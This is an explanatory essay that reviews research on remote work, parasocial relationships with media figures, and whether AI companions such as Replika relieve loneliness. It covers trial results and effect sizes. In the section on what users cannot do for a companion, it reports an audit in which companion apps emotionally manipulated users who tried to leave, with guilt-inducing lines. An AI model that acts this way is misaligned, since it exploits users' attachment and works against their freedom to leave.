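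The larger trial compared five office days a week with three for six months among 1,612 graduate employees of the Chinese travel company Trip.com. The British Psychological Society's *Hybrid workers are more satisfied, quit less than onsite workers* reports that the hybrid group was more satisfied with work and with life. *How Hybrid Working From Home Works Out* (Bloom, Han and Liang, 2022) found that hybrid work cut resignations by a third. These results provide little evidence about loneliness and none about fully remote workers, but they make it unlikely that working from home two days a week causes serious unhappiness in the first six months.

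### What calls and messages did not replace

Remote workers kept in touch with colleagues through calls and messages, but they lost a shared workplace and its chance encounters. If the American estimates are right, calls and messages did not make up for that loss among people living alone, at least when their distress is compared with that of people working on site. This fits the lockdown diaries, in which video calls, many of them probably work meetings, were barely related to mental health.

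The contact that remained also became narrower. Emanuel and Harrington report that people working from home get less feedback from colleagues and contact fewer people outside their own teams. Encounters with strangers disappeared too. In an experiment the two economists describe, commuters told to talk to a stranger were happier afterwards than those who kept quiet as usual, which surprised the commuters.

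Emanuel and Harrington write that American adults form more friendships at the office than anywhere else. If teams that went remote in 2020 have relied on friendships they already had, remote work should harm newer employees more. Baktash found no significant difference between employees with short and long service, but that was in 2021, when a difference may not have had time to appear.

Remote work is still an imperfect test of contact through screens, because it changes much else. In Pallais's example, it saves 50 minutes of commuting a day, which can go to children or sleep. Someone who no longer commutes can also move to a cheaper town, away from friends as well as colleagues. In Germany, home workers were more likely to work in the evening and slightly less satisfied with their leisure, homes and family life. The American estimates combine all of these effects. In HRD's *People love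 remote work. Their mental health may not*, Harrington said she was surprised not to find large benefits for people with partners and children, given the commuting time they saved. They may have gained from the extra time and lost about as much from seeing less of their colleagues.

### Why people want it anyway

Emanuel told NPR that workers would give up 4% to 10% of their pay to work remotely. That is surprising if remote work makes people more distressed.

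Emanuel and Harrington think the harms of remote work are hard to notice. A traffic jam is obvious, but loneliness that builds up over a year is easy to blame on a break-up or a new job. Nicholas Epley, a behavioural scientist at the University of Chicago, adds that people underestimate how well a conversation will go, so they may undervalue having colleagues around to talk to. Experience seems to correct some of these mistakes. In an earlier trial at a Chinese call centre, which Baktash cites, a quarter of the employees assigned to work from home went back to the office because they were lonely.

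People may also choose remote work knowing that it makes them feel a little worse, as a father might so that he can collect his daughter from school every day. Harrington told CIDRAP that people for whom the benefits exceed the drawbacks are "in the minority", but a distress questionnaire can't establish that because it doesn't measure the value of time with a child or a cheaper house.

Part of the puzzle comes from survey wording. Scientific American reports that about 80% of workers want to work from home at least one day a week, but someone who wants one or two days at home isn't asking for isolation. Bloom, who ran the Trip.com trial, told the magazine that the best policy for mental health is to "let people choose".

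Employees can't individually decide how many of their colleagues will be in the office. As in the hypothetical lunch club, each person who stays away makes the place less worth visiting for everyone else. An employee who lives alone and wants to see her colleagues may travel for an hour, find six empty desks and spend the day on video calls. She will reasonably stay at home the next week, and a survey will count her as preferring remote work. Emanuel and colleagues suggest that employers coordinate office days, which would give her company without requiring anyone to come in five days a week.

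## What do people get from one-sided relationships with media figures?

Some people miss a television newsreader when she goes on holiday, even though she never answers them as a remote colleague would. If such a parasocial relationship does them good, the benefit must come from something other than her responding to them.

### From television hosts to social surrogates

Donald Horton and R. Richard Wohl introduced the idea of one-sided relationships with media figures in a 1956 essay in the journal *Psychiatry*. They wrote that radio, television and film "give the illusion of face-to-face relationship with the performer" (quoted in *Parasocial relationships, ‘stans’, and ‘try guys’*). They based this on watching broadcasters at work, not on experiments, according to AURA Lab's *Parasocial interaction*. They thought that for most people these attachments complement an ordinary social life.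 They worried only about people who had no other relationships, or who believed that the performer returned their feelings.

Later researchers distinguished a parasocial interaction, which lasts only as long as the programme, from a parasocial relationship, which continues between programmes.

*Social surrogacy* (Derrick, Gabriel and Hugenberg, 2009) went further than Horton and Wohl with its social surrogacy hypothesis, which holds that a favourite programme can make people feel that they belong when they have had no real company. *Social Surrogates, Social Motivations, and Everyday Activities* (Gabriel, Valenti and Young, 2016) compares such programmes to the cloth "mothers" that comforted the infant monkeys in Harry Harlow's experiments. It cites theorists who argue that human brains evolved long before television and are bad at telling people on a screen from people in the room. That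 might help explain why American adults spend 56% of their leisure time on television and films and only 13% on socialising, although television is also cheap and requires no planning.

### How the 2009 experiments worked

In the first of four studies, 701 students reported turning to favourite programmes when they were lonely and feeling less lonely while watching them. They did not report this about watching whatever happened to be on. Since any programme can pass the time, the difference suggests that the benefit may come from characters the viewer knows well. Still, the study relied on students' own accounts of what usually helps them.

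The other three studies were experiments, and University at Buffalo's *A Warm TV Can Drive Away Feelings of Loneliness and Rejection* (2009) gives their sample sizes. In one, 116 participants first wrote about a conflict with someone close to them. Half then wrote about their favourite programme and half about watching whatever was on. Recalling a conflict normally made people feel rejected and lowered their mood and self-esteem, but these effects disappeared among those who then wrote about a favourite programme.

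In another experiment, 102 students wrote longer descriptions of favourite programmes, but not of other programmes, after the researchers had heightened their need to belong. The last experiment, with 222 participants, compared essays about a favourite programme with essays about programmes watched "when nothing else is on" or about an academic achievement. Thinking about the favourite programme made words related to rejection come to mind less readily. Remembering an achievement is also pleasant but not especially social, so good mood alone probably doesn't explain the result.

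None of these experiments compared a favourite programme with a friend, and the participants wrote about television instead of watching it. The researchers also left open whether a programme satisfies the need to belong or only suppresses it for a while. Gabriel and colleagues later gave examples of how flexibly people handle basic needs, such as chewing coca leaves when food is scarce and drinking coffee when short of sleep. Coca and coffee dull hunger and tiredness without replacing food or sleep. If favourite programmes work the same way, they could help someone through a bad evening but leave her as short of company as before.

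### How media figures compare with friends

In *People perceive parasocial relationships to be effective at fulfilling emotional needs* (2024), Lotun and colleagues report three studies with 3,085 participants in all. Participants rated strong parasocial ties, for example with a favourite YouTuber, as better than acquaintances at meeting their emotional needs, but worse than close relationships. The comparison with acquaintances somewhat favours parasocial ties, since it sets a strong one-sided tie against a weak two-sided one, and few people take their troubles to acquaintances.

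In the third study, when researchers reminded participants of rejection, those with high self-esteem expected their media figures to respond to their needs, just as they expect friends and partners to. A YouTuber with a million subscribers can't respond to one viewer's bad day, so these participants seem to have carried over expectations from their other relationships. The result also suggests that insecure people aren't the only ones who look to media figures for comfort.

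But the participants were rating how effective they thought these relationships would be. Lotun and colleagues didn't measure whether anyone felt better after watching a YouTuber, or compare that with the effect of talking to an acquaintance. People can be wrong about this, like the commuters who were surprised to enjoy talking to a stranger. If people generally underestimate casual conversation, they will also underrate their acquaintances, and media figures will look better by comparison than they should.

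Stein, Liebers and Faiss (2022), in *Feeling Better…but Also Less Lonely*, randomly assigned 151 German-speaking adults to write about a favourite media character, write about a close friend or relative, or solve puzzles. Both writing groups had to write for at least four minutes. Before and after the task, everyone rated their current loneliness and negative mood on scales from 1 to 5.

| Task | Change in loneliness | Change in negative mood |
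|---|---|---|
| Writing about a media character | −0.03 | −0.19 |
| Writing about a friend or relative | −0.24 | −0.21 |
| Solving puzzles | −0.04 | −0.07 |

Thinking about a media character improved mood by about as much as thinking about a friend, but it reduced loneliness no more than naming capital cities did. Loneliness differed by 0.59 SD between the friend and media groups (interval 0.18 to 1.01), which is unlikely to be due to chance.

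The mood result is less certain. Thinking about a media character improved mood by 0.41 SD compared with the puzzles, which was barely significant. The printed interval, −0.09 to 0.81, includes zero, but the lower figure may be a misprint, since an interval centred on 0.41 and ending at 0.81 would start at about 0.01. Only about 40 people wrote about a media character, too few to establish that characters are as good as friends for mood.

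Stein's finding on loneliness seems to conflict with the 2009 experiments, but the two teams tested people in different moods. Derrick and colleagues first made people feel rejected, then tested whether a favourite programme made them feel better. Stein and colleagues did nothing to upset their participants, most of whom were not very lonely. A programme might comfort people only after something upsetting, such as a quarrel. However, thinking about a friend reduced loneliness even in Stein's group, and the lonelier participants gained no more from thinking about a media character than the others did. Watching the character might have worked better than writing about him, but neither team tested this.

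### Do these ties reduce lasting loneliness?

A four-minute writing task can't show the effects of years of watching, and there is little longer-term evidence. *Parasocial Engagement With Social Media Influencers and Mental Health Outcomes* (Li, Liu and Liu, 2026) pooled 17 studies of attachment to influencers, mostly among teenagers, students and young adults. Stronger attachment correlated with better outcomes such as wellbeing (0.38) and with worse ones such as compulsive social media use (0.24). The same teenager could both enjoy a creator's videos and be unable to stop checking for new ones.

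Li and colleagues planned to make loneliness a main outcome, but none of the 17 studies they found lists it as one. Nearly all were surveys taken at one point in time, so any link between wellbeing and warm feelings towards influencers may exist because cheerful people feel warmer towards them. To learn about lasting loneliness, researchers would have to follow viewers for months, and preferably randomly assign what they watched.

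### Do lonely people compensate?

Tukachinsky, Walter and Saucier (2020), in *Antecedents and Effects of Parasocial Relationships*, combined four decades of research and found no significant link between social deficiencies and parasocial relationships. They describe these relationships as an extension of social life, which is how Horton and Wohl saw them for most people. The finding is evidence against the common explanation that people form parasocial relationships to make up for a lack of friends, because lonelier people would then have stronger ones on average.

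This is decent evidence against the stereotype of the friendless fan, but weaker evidence against the idea that people use media figures to compensate for loneliness. Suppose lonely people do turn to a favourite host, and this makes them less lonely. By the time a researcher surveyed them, the correlation between loneliness and attachment could have shrunk to nothing. The researcher couldn't tell from the survey whether this had happened or whether loneliness and attachment were unrelated.

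The claim has more support when it is limited to immediate social needs rather than general loneliness. Stein and colleagues report that the same meta-analysis found a fairly strong correlation, 0.41, between these needs and parasocial experiences. They also cite research by Bond in which people who kept strictly to distancing rules early in the pandemic had especially intense parasocial experiences, whether or not they were short of friends. PsyPost's *People with unfulfilled romantic needs form stronger attachments to fictional characters* describes a similar pattern for romance. *Characterising the Influence of Parasocial Experience on the Media Figures’ Audiences*, a 2026 review, treats compensation as temporary support that tends to fade once people's needs are met elsewhere. Some studies do link parasocial ties to loneliness. In *Physical activity and adolescents' parasocial relationships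 with virtual idols*, for example, lonelier adolescents reported stronger ties to virtual performers.

Diaries can capture these short-lived needs better than a single questionnaire. *When Do Real-World Rejections Motivate People to Seek Out Symbolic Social Bonds* (Murray et al., 2025) combines four diary studies of 2,794 people in the United States and Britain, all conducted in the first six months of the pandemic. Each day people recorded how hurt or rejected they felt, and how much time they had spent with friends, family and partners and on favourite programmes, books, celebrities and YouTubers.

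Feeling hurt predicted more time with media figures the next day only if the person had also spent more time than usual with people close to them. Murray et al. think that people who can't get away from someone hurtful turn to media figures as safer company. They found the same pattern in a survey of 691 students taken just before the pandemic. Students who felt disconnected from others turned more to favourite shows and celebrities only if they had recently spent a lot of time with friends and family.

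The effect in the diaries was tiny. On a day with more company than usual, going from not hurt at all to the maximum of 6 would raise the next day's time with media figures by about 0.06 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Murray et al. also found no significant effect on time spent following the news, which they take as a sign that people wanted safety and not just distraction. But the estimate for news was about two-thirds as large as the one for favourite media, so these data can't clearly separate the two motives. The questions also didn't ask whether people watched alone. A family stuck indoors may quarrel more and watch more television together without anyone seeking refuge in the characters.

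### When the tie ends

A television company can end thousands of these relationships at once by ending a show. The Australian soap opera *Neighbours* stopped in 2022 after 37 years, and Gerace (2024), in *When TV neighbours become good friends*, surveyed 1,289 fans shortly afterwards. Fans who felt closer to a favourite character and empathised more with them reported more grief, as did those who identified more strongly as fans. The survey covered only fans who chose to take part, so it doesn't show how a typical viewer felt.

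Gerace also reviews earlier research on parasocial break-ups. After the last episode of *Friends*, students who were lonelier or more attached to their favourite character were more distressed. So even if lonely people don't form stronger attachments on average, they may suffer more when one ends. Scientific American's *Loss of TV Friends Can Cause Distress* reports that when the Hollywood writers' strike of 2007–08 interrupted many series, the students most upset were those who watched for companionship.

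This distress is good evidence that the attachments are real to people, but much weaker evidence that the attachments did them good, since people can badly miss things that didn't benefit them.

### What a media figure cannot give

A television host can't drive a viewer home from hospital or notice that she has lost weight. He also can't get to know her, because he can't hear what she says to the screen. An AI companion differs here because it responds to what its user says. The host also doesn't need her. If she stops watching, the programme goes on as before, whereas a choir that loses an alto may have to change its repertoire. He also can't introduce her to his friends, as a friend could, which is how many social circles grow.

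Fans can get some of these things from one another. Gerace cites research in which people who had more contact with fellow fans were also more satisfied with their personal and family relationships. In that case, the media figure gives strangers something to talk about, and any practical help or introductions come from the other fans.

Few people are likely to expect practical help from a newsreader, such as a lift to hospital. Lotun's participants ranked media figures below the people close to them, so they evidently saw a difference. Gabriel and Schneider (2024) suggest in *The Need for Social Embeddedness* that people follow celebrities and watch television partly to feel that they belong to society at large, which a few close friends may not provide. If so, a favourite programme and a friend meet different needs, and it makes little sense to criticise the programme for not doing what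 a friend does.

The reply works well for viewers who have other people to rely on. A widow with no visitors still has nobody to collect her prescriptions, even if she expects little from television. But her alternative to a favourite programme may be an empty evening, and Derrick has said that television may comfort people whose health or circumstances keep them from company. Derrick was more worried about people who reject family and friends in favour of television.

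The writers' strike was a small test of how common that is. If favourite series had been keeping students away from their friends, the students should have socialised more when the series stopped, but Scientific American reports that they didn't. This is evidence against simple displacement, at least over a few months. Displacement could still happen more slowly, if someone spends their evenings with the same characters for years and has few friends left to ring when the series ends.

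## Does evidence about people on screens carry over to AI companions?

We can learn little about AI companions from video therapy or church services watched at home, because the therapist and the congregation were living people. Therapy has nearly equal results by video and in person, which might seem hopeful for companions, while people who watch church services at home feel only a weak sense of connection, which might seem a reason for doubt. An AI companion also differs from a newsreader because it would answer within seconds, whereas a viewer who writes to her favourite newsreader will probably hear nothing back.

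### The untested combination

A video call lets people talk without being in the same place, but an AI companion removes the other person while providing as many replies, or more. Even if being in the same room contributed nothing to therapy, we still wouldn't know what happens without a therapist. The trials comparing video with in-person therapy had a therapist in both groups, so they can't show what having one contributes.

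Online worship is also a poor guide to the effects of AI companions, because viewers at home lose both replies from other people and the physical presence of the congregation, and the surveys can't separate the effects of the two losses. An AI companion would make up only for the lost replies.

Readers may want to combine the findings to calculate the missing case. The points below are invented and show how much each kind of contact lowers a person's loneliness score.

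| | Replies to this individual | Does not reply |
|---|---|---|
| Living person | Friend on a video call: 3 points | YouTuber: 1 point |
| No living person | AI companion: unknown | Character in a novel: 1 point |

Replies from living people add 2 points. If replies add as much when no person is replying, the companion is worth 3 points, the same as the friend. But if a reply helps only because a person took the trouble to give it, the companion is worth 1 point, the same as the novel. Both theories fit the three known numbers, so more research on therapists, livestreams or television hosts, however good, couldn't decide between them.

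The earlier evidence shows that contact from a distance can ease loneliness. Phone calls from strangers did so for housebound Texans. If AI companions fail to do the same, it will have to be for some reason other than the lack of a shared place.

### Why replies might be enough

Loneliness is a feeling, so perhaps anything that makes people feel heard can relieve it. Psychologists use "feeling heard" to mean the sense that someone has understood, validated and valued what one said. Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* points out that human listeners get distracted, impatient and burnt out. A chatbot can respond to someone talking about the same divorce many times without these problems.

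Some experimental work supports this account. Dolan (2026), in the PsyPost article *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI*, reports that people felt closer to a chatbot when they felt it had understood and validated them. In one experiment, 163 Italians chatted for eight minutes with a chatbot that researchers had set to be warm, factual or neither. The chats were too short to show whether the impressions people formed would last.

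De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, makes a more ambitious case using attachment theory, which psychologists first developed to explain infants' bonds with their caregivers. An attachment has four usual signs, and De Freitas argues that users of AI companions show all of them:

- They stay close to the companion. Some of the 14 Replika users in one interview study kept the app open while they worked.
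- They suffer when they lose it. After Replika removed a feature for erotic role play, users' posts on Reddit became sadder and showed more signs of poor mental health.
- They go to it for comfort when distressed.
- They use it as a secure base, meaning that its support gives them the confidence to try things elsewhere. De Freitas considers the evidence for this the most tentative.

In a survey he describes, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member. They expected to mourn it more than any other technology, though less than a pet. But ChatGPT users ranked the chatbot below every human relationship they were asked about. Attachment therefore seems to depend on the product, or on who chooses it, and not just on fluent replies.

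As with the fans who grieved for *Neighbours*, users' attachment to a companion doesn't show that it is good for them. The Replika survey covered only active users, so it missed people who had tried the app and stopped using it. A companion can also easily rank above a user's friends if those friends aren't very close.

De Freitas also compares companions with objects, celebrities, pets and people on seven features, and concludes that companions have all seven. He suggests that they may surpass human partners in being always available and reliably uncritical. But he chose the features because they might strengthen attachment, so the list leaves out practical help. Several features depend on how a companion seems to users. It counts as empathetic if it seems to understand them, and as sentient if they perceive an inner life. A company can therefore build a product that scores well on the list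 but isn't much like a friend.

### What the user cannot do for the companion

Relationship researchers look at what both people put into a relationship. Smith, Bradbury and Karney (2025), in *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, apply more than fifty years of this research to chatbots. They accept that people and chatbots can influence each other, talk often about many subjects, and produce feelings of connection. Their main objection is that chatbots make only superficial requests, so users miss the benefits of negotiating with a partner and sacrificing for one, and the chatbot may reinforce their bad behaviour.

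Someone who spends their only free Saturday helping a friend move house learns that they are useful, gets practice in putting up with other people, and can reasonably ask for help when they move, even though helping is a nuisance. An AI companion never needs this kind of help, so its user doesn't get the benefits of giving it.

Companions can, however, act as if they need something. De Freitas argues that they engage people's motive to give care as well as their wish to receive it. He cites an audit of five companion platforms, all of which used emotional manipulation when users tried to leave, with lines such as "I exist solely for you, remember?" If a user believes in the need, or just responds to it by habit, comforting the companion might give her some of the satisfaction of comforting a friend. But the companion can't give her practical help in return, such as looking after her children.

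Shared history raises a similar difficulty. A companion may store years of conversation and mention a user's late husband at the right moment, but it was not at their wedding, and all its information about him came from her. The company can also change the companion's personality overnight, as Replika's users discovered.

When a friend returns your call, that is also some evidence that she cares about you, because she could have chosen not to. Suppose a friend who cares returns nine of every ten calls, and one who doesn't care returns three. A returned call is then three times as likely from the friend who cares. An AI companion answers every time, whoever is calling, so its reply may be kind and useful, but it is no evidence that the user matters to anyone.

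This argument has limits. Children don't choose their parents, and therapists are paid to turn up, yet both relationships can help people a great deal. But parents can still neglect a child, and a patient with panic attacks mainly wants the attacks to stop. Being chosen probably matters more for feeling valued than for calming down after a bad day.

Many users seem to understand this. The interviewees in *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025) formed deep attachments while denying that chatbots had "real" human qualities. Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, sorted 467 British and American adults who used AI socially into five groups. Even the most attached group, of about 30 people, rated their companion's capacity for feelings at an average of only 3.94 on a scale from 1 to 7. A strong bond evidently doesn't require a firm belief that the software has a mind.

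The five groups accounted for 34% of the variation in how far AI made people feel close and cared for, but only 4% of the variation in loneliness. This difference is partly a result of the method, because Sahandi and Banks sorted people by how close they felt to their companion and then compared the groups' answers to a similar question. Still, it fits the idea that someone can have a satisfying relationship with an AI while the rest of their social life stays much the same. The most attached group was also the least lonely, but a single survey can't show why.

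### Who wrote the reply, and who people think wrote it

Critics and defenders of AI companions disagree about whether comfort depends on the words or on the person behind them. Researchers can separate the two by varying what they tell participants about who wrote the words, which may involve lying. In *AI can help people feel heard* (2024), Yin, Jia and Wakslak had people describe a complex situation in their lives, then gave them a reply written by either a human or an AI. The researchers also varied whether they told people the reply came from a human or an AI.

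People felt more heard by messages written by AI than by messages written by humans, but less heard when they thought a message came from AI. When the labels were accurate, people felt about equally heard by both, according to *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*. USC reports that the AI label had a smaller negative effect on people with a positive view of AI. Companion users presumably view AI more positively than average, so knowing that a message came from AI may affect them less.

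*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 participants. An AI wrote every reply, but the researchers attributed some of them to humans. People found the supposedly human replies more empathic and supportive, especially when the replies expressed shared feeling and care. They also thought less of a "human" reply if they suspected that AI had helped to write it. That could become a problem for friends who keep in touch through screens. In European Friends of the Hebrew University's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI*, the researchers warn that messages may stop seeming sincere as people come to assume that AI wrote them.

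In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) studied the start of a friendship instead of a single reply. For fifteen minutes, German students exchanged answers to increasingly personal questions with a partner they couldn't see. Their average closeness ratings afterwards are below. I derived the figures for people told that they had an AI partner from the overall averages, so they are approximate.

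| Who wrote the partner's answers | Told it was a human | Told it was an AI |
|---|---|---|
| A human | 3.85 | About 3.7 |
| An AI | 4.48 | About 3.7 |

The AI was better at creating closeness only when participants thought it was human. When the labels were accurate, the human scored 3.85 and the AI about 3.7, which is nearly equal. Averaged across human and AI writers, the AI label lowered closeness by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Participants who were told their partner was an AI still felt about a point closer to it than they had at the start.

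But Kleinert and colleagues had prepared all the answers in advance, so nothing the students wrote could affect the replies. If people feel closer to a partner who hasn't read what they wrote, a closeness rating after fifteen minutes is weak evidence of a relationship. The AI also did well by disclosing more about itself than the humans did, but it was describing the invented life of a fictional student, which a companion that is honest about being software couldn't claim as its own.

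*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) also found that people rated AI replies higher than human ones, even when the replies were honestly labelled. Participants could choose between human and AI replies, and they chose human ones more often. Because they picked their own source, people who liked AI contributed more of its ratings. In the first two studies, the human replies came from five undergraduates writing to a list of imaginary sufferers. A third study used better human replies, some of them by trained crisis responders.

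Sometimes the AI label even helps. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026), in *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, asked 600 employed Americans to imagine arriving late for work at a bookshop and played them a recording of a rude supervisor. Participants wrote about the incident and then all heard the same supportive message. Those who thought it came from an AI were 0.57 SD less anxious afterwards than those who thought it came from a coworker, and they were less afraid that the listener would judge them. Participants might have worried that a coworker would gossip, but the result held in a second experiment that also included a stranger on a support hotline.

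These findings are compatible with Rubin's because Rubin and colleagues mostly asked how caring a reply seemed, while Raveendhran and Foulk asked how people felt about themselves and their day. A listener that can't think badly of you is easier to confess to, but its approval also means less. Someone might sensibly tell a chatbot about a humiliating mistake at work and still want a friend to tell her that she is good company.

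None of these experiments compared AI with a close friend. They mostly used a few minutes of contact with strangers, who shared no past with the participant and had little reason to care about her future. An AI is at the least disadvantage when compared with people like these.

### Would a voice or a robot body help?

A voice makes an AI companion more like a telephone call. In the experiment with stressed girls, a call from their mother helped about as much as her presence and much more than her messages. But the girls knew whose voice it was, so we can't infer from this result how a synthetic voice would affect them. A robot can also share a place with the user and be touched, but it still doesn't provide a living person or a surrounding group.

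*Wired for companionship* (Mehrabi and Ghezelbash, 2025) combined 19 studies of robots and voice assistants with 1,083 older adults. Loneliness fell by 0.59 SD on average (interval 0.26 to 0.92). That probably overstates the effect, because 11 of the studies had no control group and small studies with disappointing results seem to be missing. In the eight controlled studies, loneliness fell by 0.88 SD. The paper reports this result as significant, but the printed interval includes zero. A missing minus sign would explain the discrepancy.

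Mehrabi and Ghezelbash found no significant difference between robotic pets, humanoid robots and voice assistants, and concluded that sophisticated hardware matters less than the meaning people give to it. Their data can't support that conclusion. The estimated difference between voice assistants and robotic pets was almost zero, but its interval extended 1 standard deviation in each direction, so having a body could still make a large difference.

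*Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety* (Satake, Costello and colleagues, 2026) found average before-and-after improvements of 0.48 standard deviations with talking robots and 0.27 with chatbots and voice assistants, but these estimates are too imprecise to establish a difference between the two. Only one of the 17 studies used a large language model, the technology behind ChatGPT, and it didn't report enough data to be included in the averages. The averages therefore come from older devices that were much worse at conversation than current companions.

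Conversation may not be the main way AI companions reduce loneliness. In *Digital bridges to social connection*, a meta-analysis, robotic cats and seals reduced loneliness by 1.17 SD compared with no treatment, while conversational robots had almost no effect (0.08 SD). There were only two studies of each, and the participants differed, so this is a hint at most. A robotic seal can't make anyone feel heard in the usual sense, but people can hold it, stroke it and look after it, and it may give care home residents something to talk about with one another.

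The best-designed recent robot trial mainly tested human contact, because human operators, working in shifts, wrote the robot's personal replies and relatives could send messages through it. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness*, Murayama and Takase (2025) randomly assigned 73 lonely people who lived alone in and around Tokyo, with an average age of 82, to four weeks with a small talking robot or to no robot. Loneliness fell by 3.1 points more with the robot, on a scale from 20 to 80 (interval 0.4 to 5.9). The researchers had planned the trial around a difference of 7 points.

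Researchers could easily adapt this trial to fill the empty cell in the table. They could keep the robot and the daily routine, randomly assign people to replies from the operators or from a current language model, and tell each person which they were getting. Any difference in loneliness between the groups would then come from having a person at the other end, or from knowing that there was one.

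Better models won't necessarily remove users' doubts about robots. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes interviews with 17 older people in London and 8 patients with mild cognitive impairment in Osaka about a robot that used a large language model. Participants liked the idea of company, but worried about delays, shallow conversation and the robot replacing human contact. Engineers can shorten the delays, but whether the robot replaces human contact depends largely on what relatives and care homes do once it is there.

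### Three predictions

If an AI's replies can comfort people but can't show them that they matter to anyone or bring them practical help, AI companions should affect momentary loneliness, lasting loneliness and social contact differently.

For people who feel lonely, talking with a companion should reduce momentary loneliness more than doing nothing or watching a video, even when they know it is an AI. Feeling heard should account for much of the difference. If a companion helped no more than writing in a diary, its replies would probably not be the reason it helps.

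AI companions should reduce lasting loneliness less than they relieve it in the moment, and less than regular contact with a person who could become a friend. Relief each evening may not make someone less lonely overall, just as a daily painkiller can ease knee pain without healing the knee. A trial would count against this prediction if, after several months, loneliness between conversations had fallen as much among companion users as among people given regular human contact.

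Companions are likely to do harm mainly where they displace human contact. A housebound man with no visitors has little contact to lose, while a student who stops going out with her flatmates could end up lonelier than if she had never installed the app. To test this, researchers need to measure how much people see each other as well as how lonely they feel, and report results separately for people who already had company. De Freitas also predicts that users who feel responsible for their companion, or guilty about leaving it, will withdraw more from other people than users who rely on it just as much for comfort but don't have those feelings.

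## Do AI companions reduce loneliness?

Many users believe they do. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, found that 19.5% of the Replika reviews they collected mentioned loneliness, compared with 0.4% of ChatGPT reviews, and 89% of the Replika reviews that mentioned it were positive. But people who soon gave up on Replika probably never wrote a review, and users who are grateful for it may be as lonely as before. To measure the app's effect on loneliness, researchers have to assign some people to use it and others to do something else.

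The trials of AI companions seem to contradict one another. In one, a chatbot relieved loneliness about as well as a human stranger did. In another, a chatbot did no better than a one-sentence diary, and in the largest, talking to AI made people lonelier. Differences in when each team measured loneliness explain much of the contradiction. Companions reduce momentary loneliness, but these trials provide no good evidence that they reduce lasting loneliness.

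### Fifteen minutes with a chatbot

In April 2023, De Freitas and colleagues paid people recruited online to spend fifteen minutes in one of five ways. Some exchanged messages with "Jessie", a companion the researchers built on OpenAI's GPT-3. Others messaged the same chatbot but were told it was human, chatted with another participant, watched YouTube, or did nothing. Everyone rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale just before and after.

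| Activity | People analysed | Loneliness before | Loneliness after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companion | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
| AI presented as a human | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | −9.9 |
| Another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 |
| Nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |

Compared with doing nothing, using the companion lowered loneliness by 11.7 points. But 4.9 of those points came from the comparison group becoming lonelier while sitting alone with their thoughts.

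De Freitas and colleagues also conclude that the companion reduced loneliness as much as a human did and more than YouTube did, but the reported statistics support both claims only weakly. The companion could have been about 7 points worse than the human stranger or 6 points better, a range wider than the whole benefit of talking to the stranger. The companion's advantage over YouTube was 3.7 points, with an interval from about 1 point in YouTube's favour to 8 in the companion's. Loneliness fell by a statistically significant amount with the companion and not with YouTube, but that doesn't make the difference between them significant.

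The researchers also excluded about half of the 601 people they recruited, mostly for misunderstanding a confusing question about the questionnaire, but they found the same pattern when they included those people. The results for the group who thought the AI was human are harder to interpret. Only 37% of the people told this believed it, and the researchers analysed only the believers, who may be more gullible or trusting and so respond differently to any conversation.

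The human partner was a stranger, as in the experiments on empathic replies, so the result is only weak evidence about whether an AI companion can match a friend.

### Does feeling heard explain the relief?

A larger experiment in May 2024 gives better evidence that the replies themselves matter. De Freitas and colleagues randomly assigned 1,381 people to spend fifteen minutes with one of three chatbots, all running on GPT-4 and differing mainly in their instructions. The first, Jessie, was caring and friendly. The second helped with any topic but stayed formal and offered no emotional response. The third declined any request that didn't involve arithmetic, unit conversion or grammar.

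Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with Jessie and by 2.1 with the formal assistant, and hardly changed with the third chatbot. The researchers report Jessie's advantage over the third chatbot as 0.50 SD, using the standard deviation of people's changes in loneliness. Using the standard deviation of their loneliness scores, as other trials usually do, gives an advantage of about 0.32 SD.

On a 100-point scale of feeling heard, people gave Jessie 71, the formal assistant 25 and the limited chatbot 12. These ratings statistically accounted for more of the difference in loneliness than ratings of how competently the chatbot handled the conversation. This fits the prediction that companions relieve loneliness by making people feel heard, but doesn't prove it. The researchers varied the chatbot's manner and not the feeling of being heard, and someone whose mood has just improved may rate everything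 about the conversation more favorably.

The comparison chatbots were also unusually unappealing to talk to for fifteen minutes. One would only convert ounces to grams, and even the formal assistant was colder than most commercial chatbots. But a further experiment in the journal version, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), showed that neither distraction nor talking about oneself fully explained the benefit. In a later review, De Freitas notes that a companion also relieved loneliness more than journaling did.

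### Does the relief last until the next day?

In April 2024, De Freitas and colleagues asked people to talk to Jessie for fifteen minutes a day for a week. This version ran on GPT-4 and could remember earlier conversations. A control group answered the same questions about loneliness once a day and did nothing else. The main analysis included the 314 chatbot users and 362 controls who completed all seven days.

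On average, loneliness fell from 36.6 points before a conversation to 30.7 afterwards, or about 0.2 SD. The fall was largest on the first day and roughly constant on later days, so people didn't seem to tire of the chatbot within a week. After their conversations, they were about 5 points less lonely than the controls.

That relief apparently did not last until the next day. If it had, the chatbot users should have begun each conversation less lonely than the controls, but the 5-point gap puts the controls' average at about 36, almost the same as the chatbot users' average before a conversation. The results show no sign of a lasting benefit, though the margin of error is about 4 points either way, so the trial could have missed a modest one. The journal version describes the effect as "momentary reductions in loneliness".

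More people dropped out of the chatbot group (23%) than the control group (14%), probably because chatting took about twenty minutes a day, while answering the control group's questions took less than two. People who disliked the chatbot may have been more likely to leave, but the results were similar when the researchers included the dropouts.

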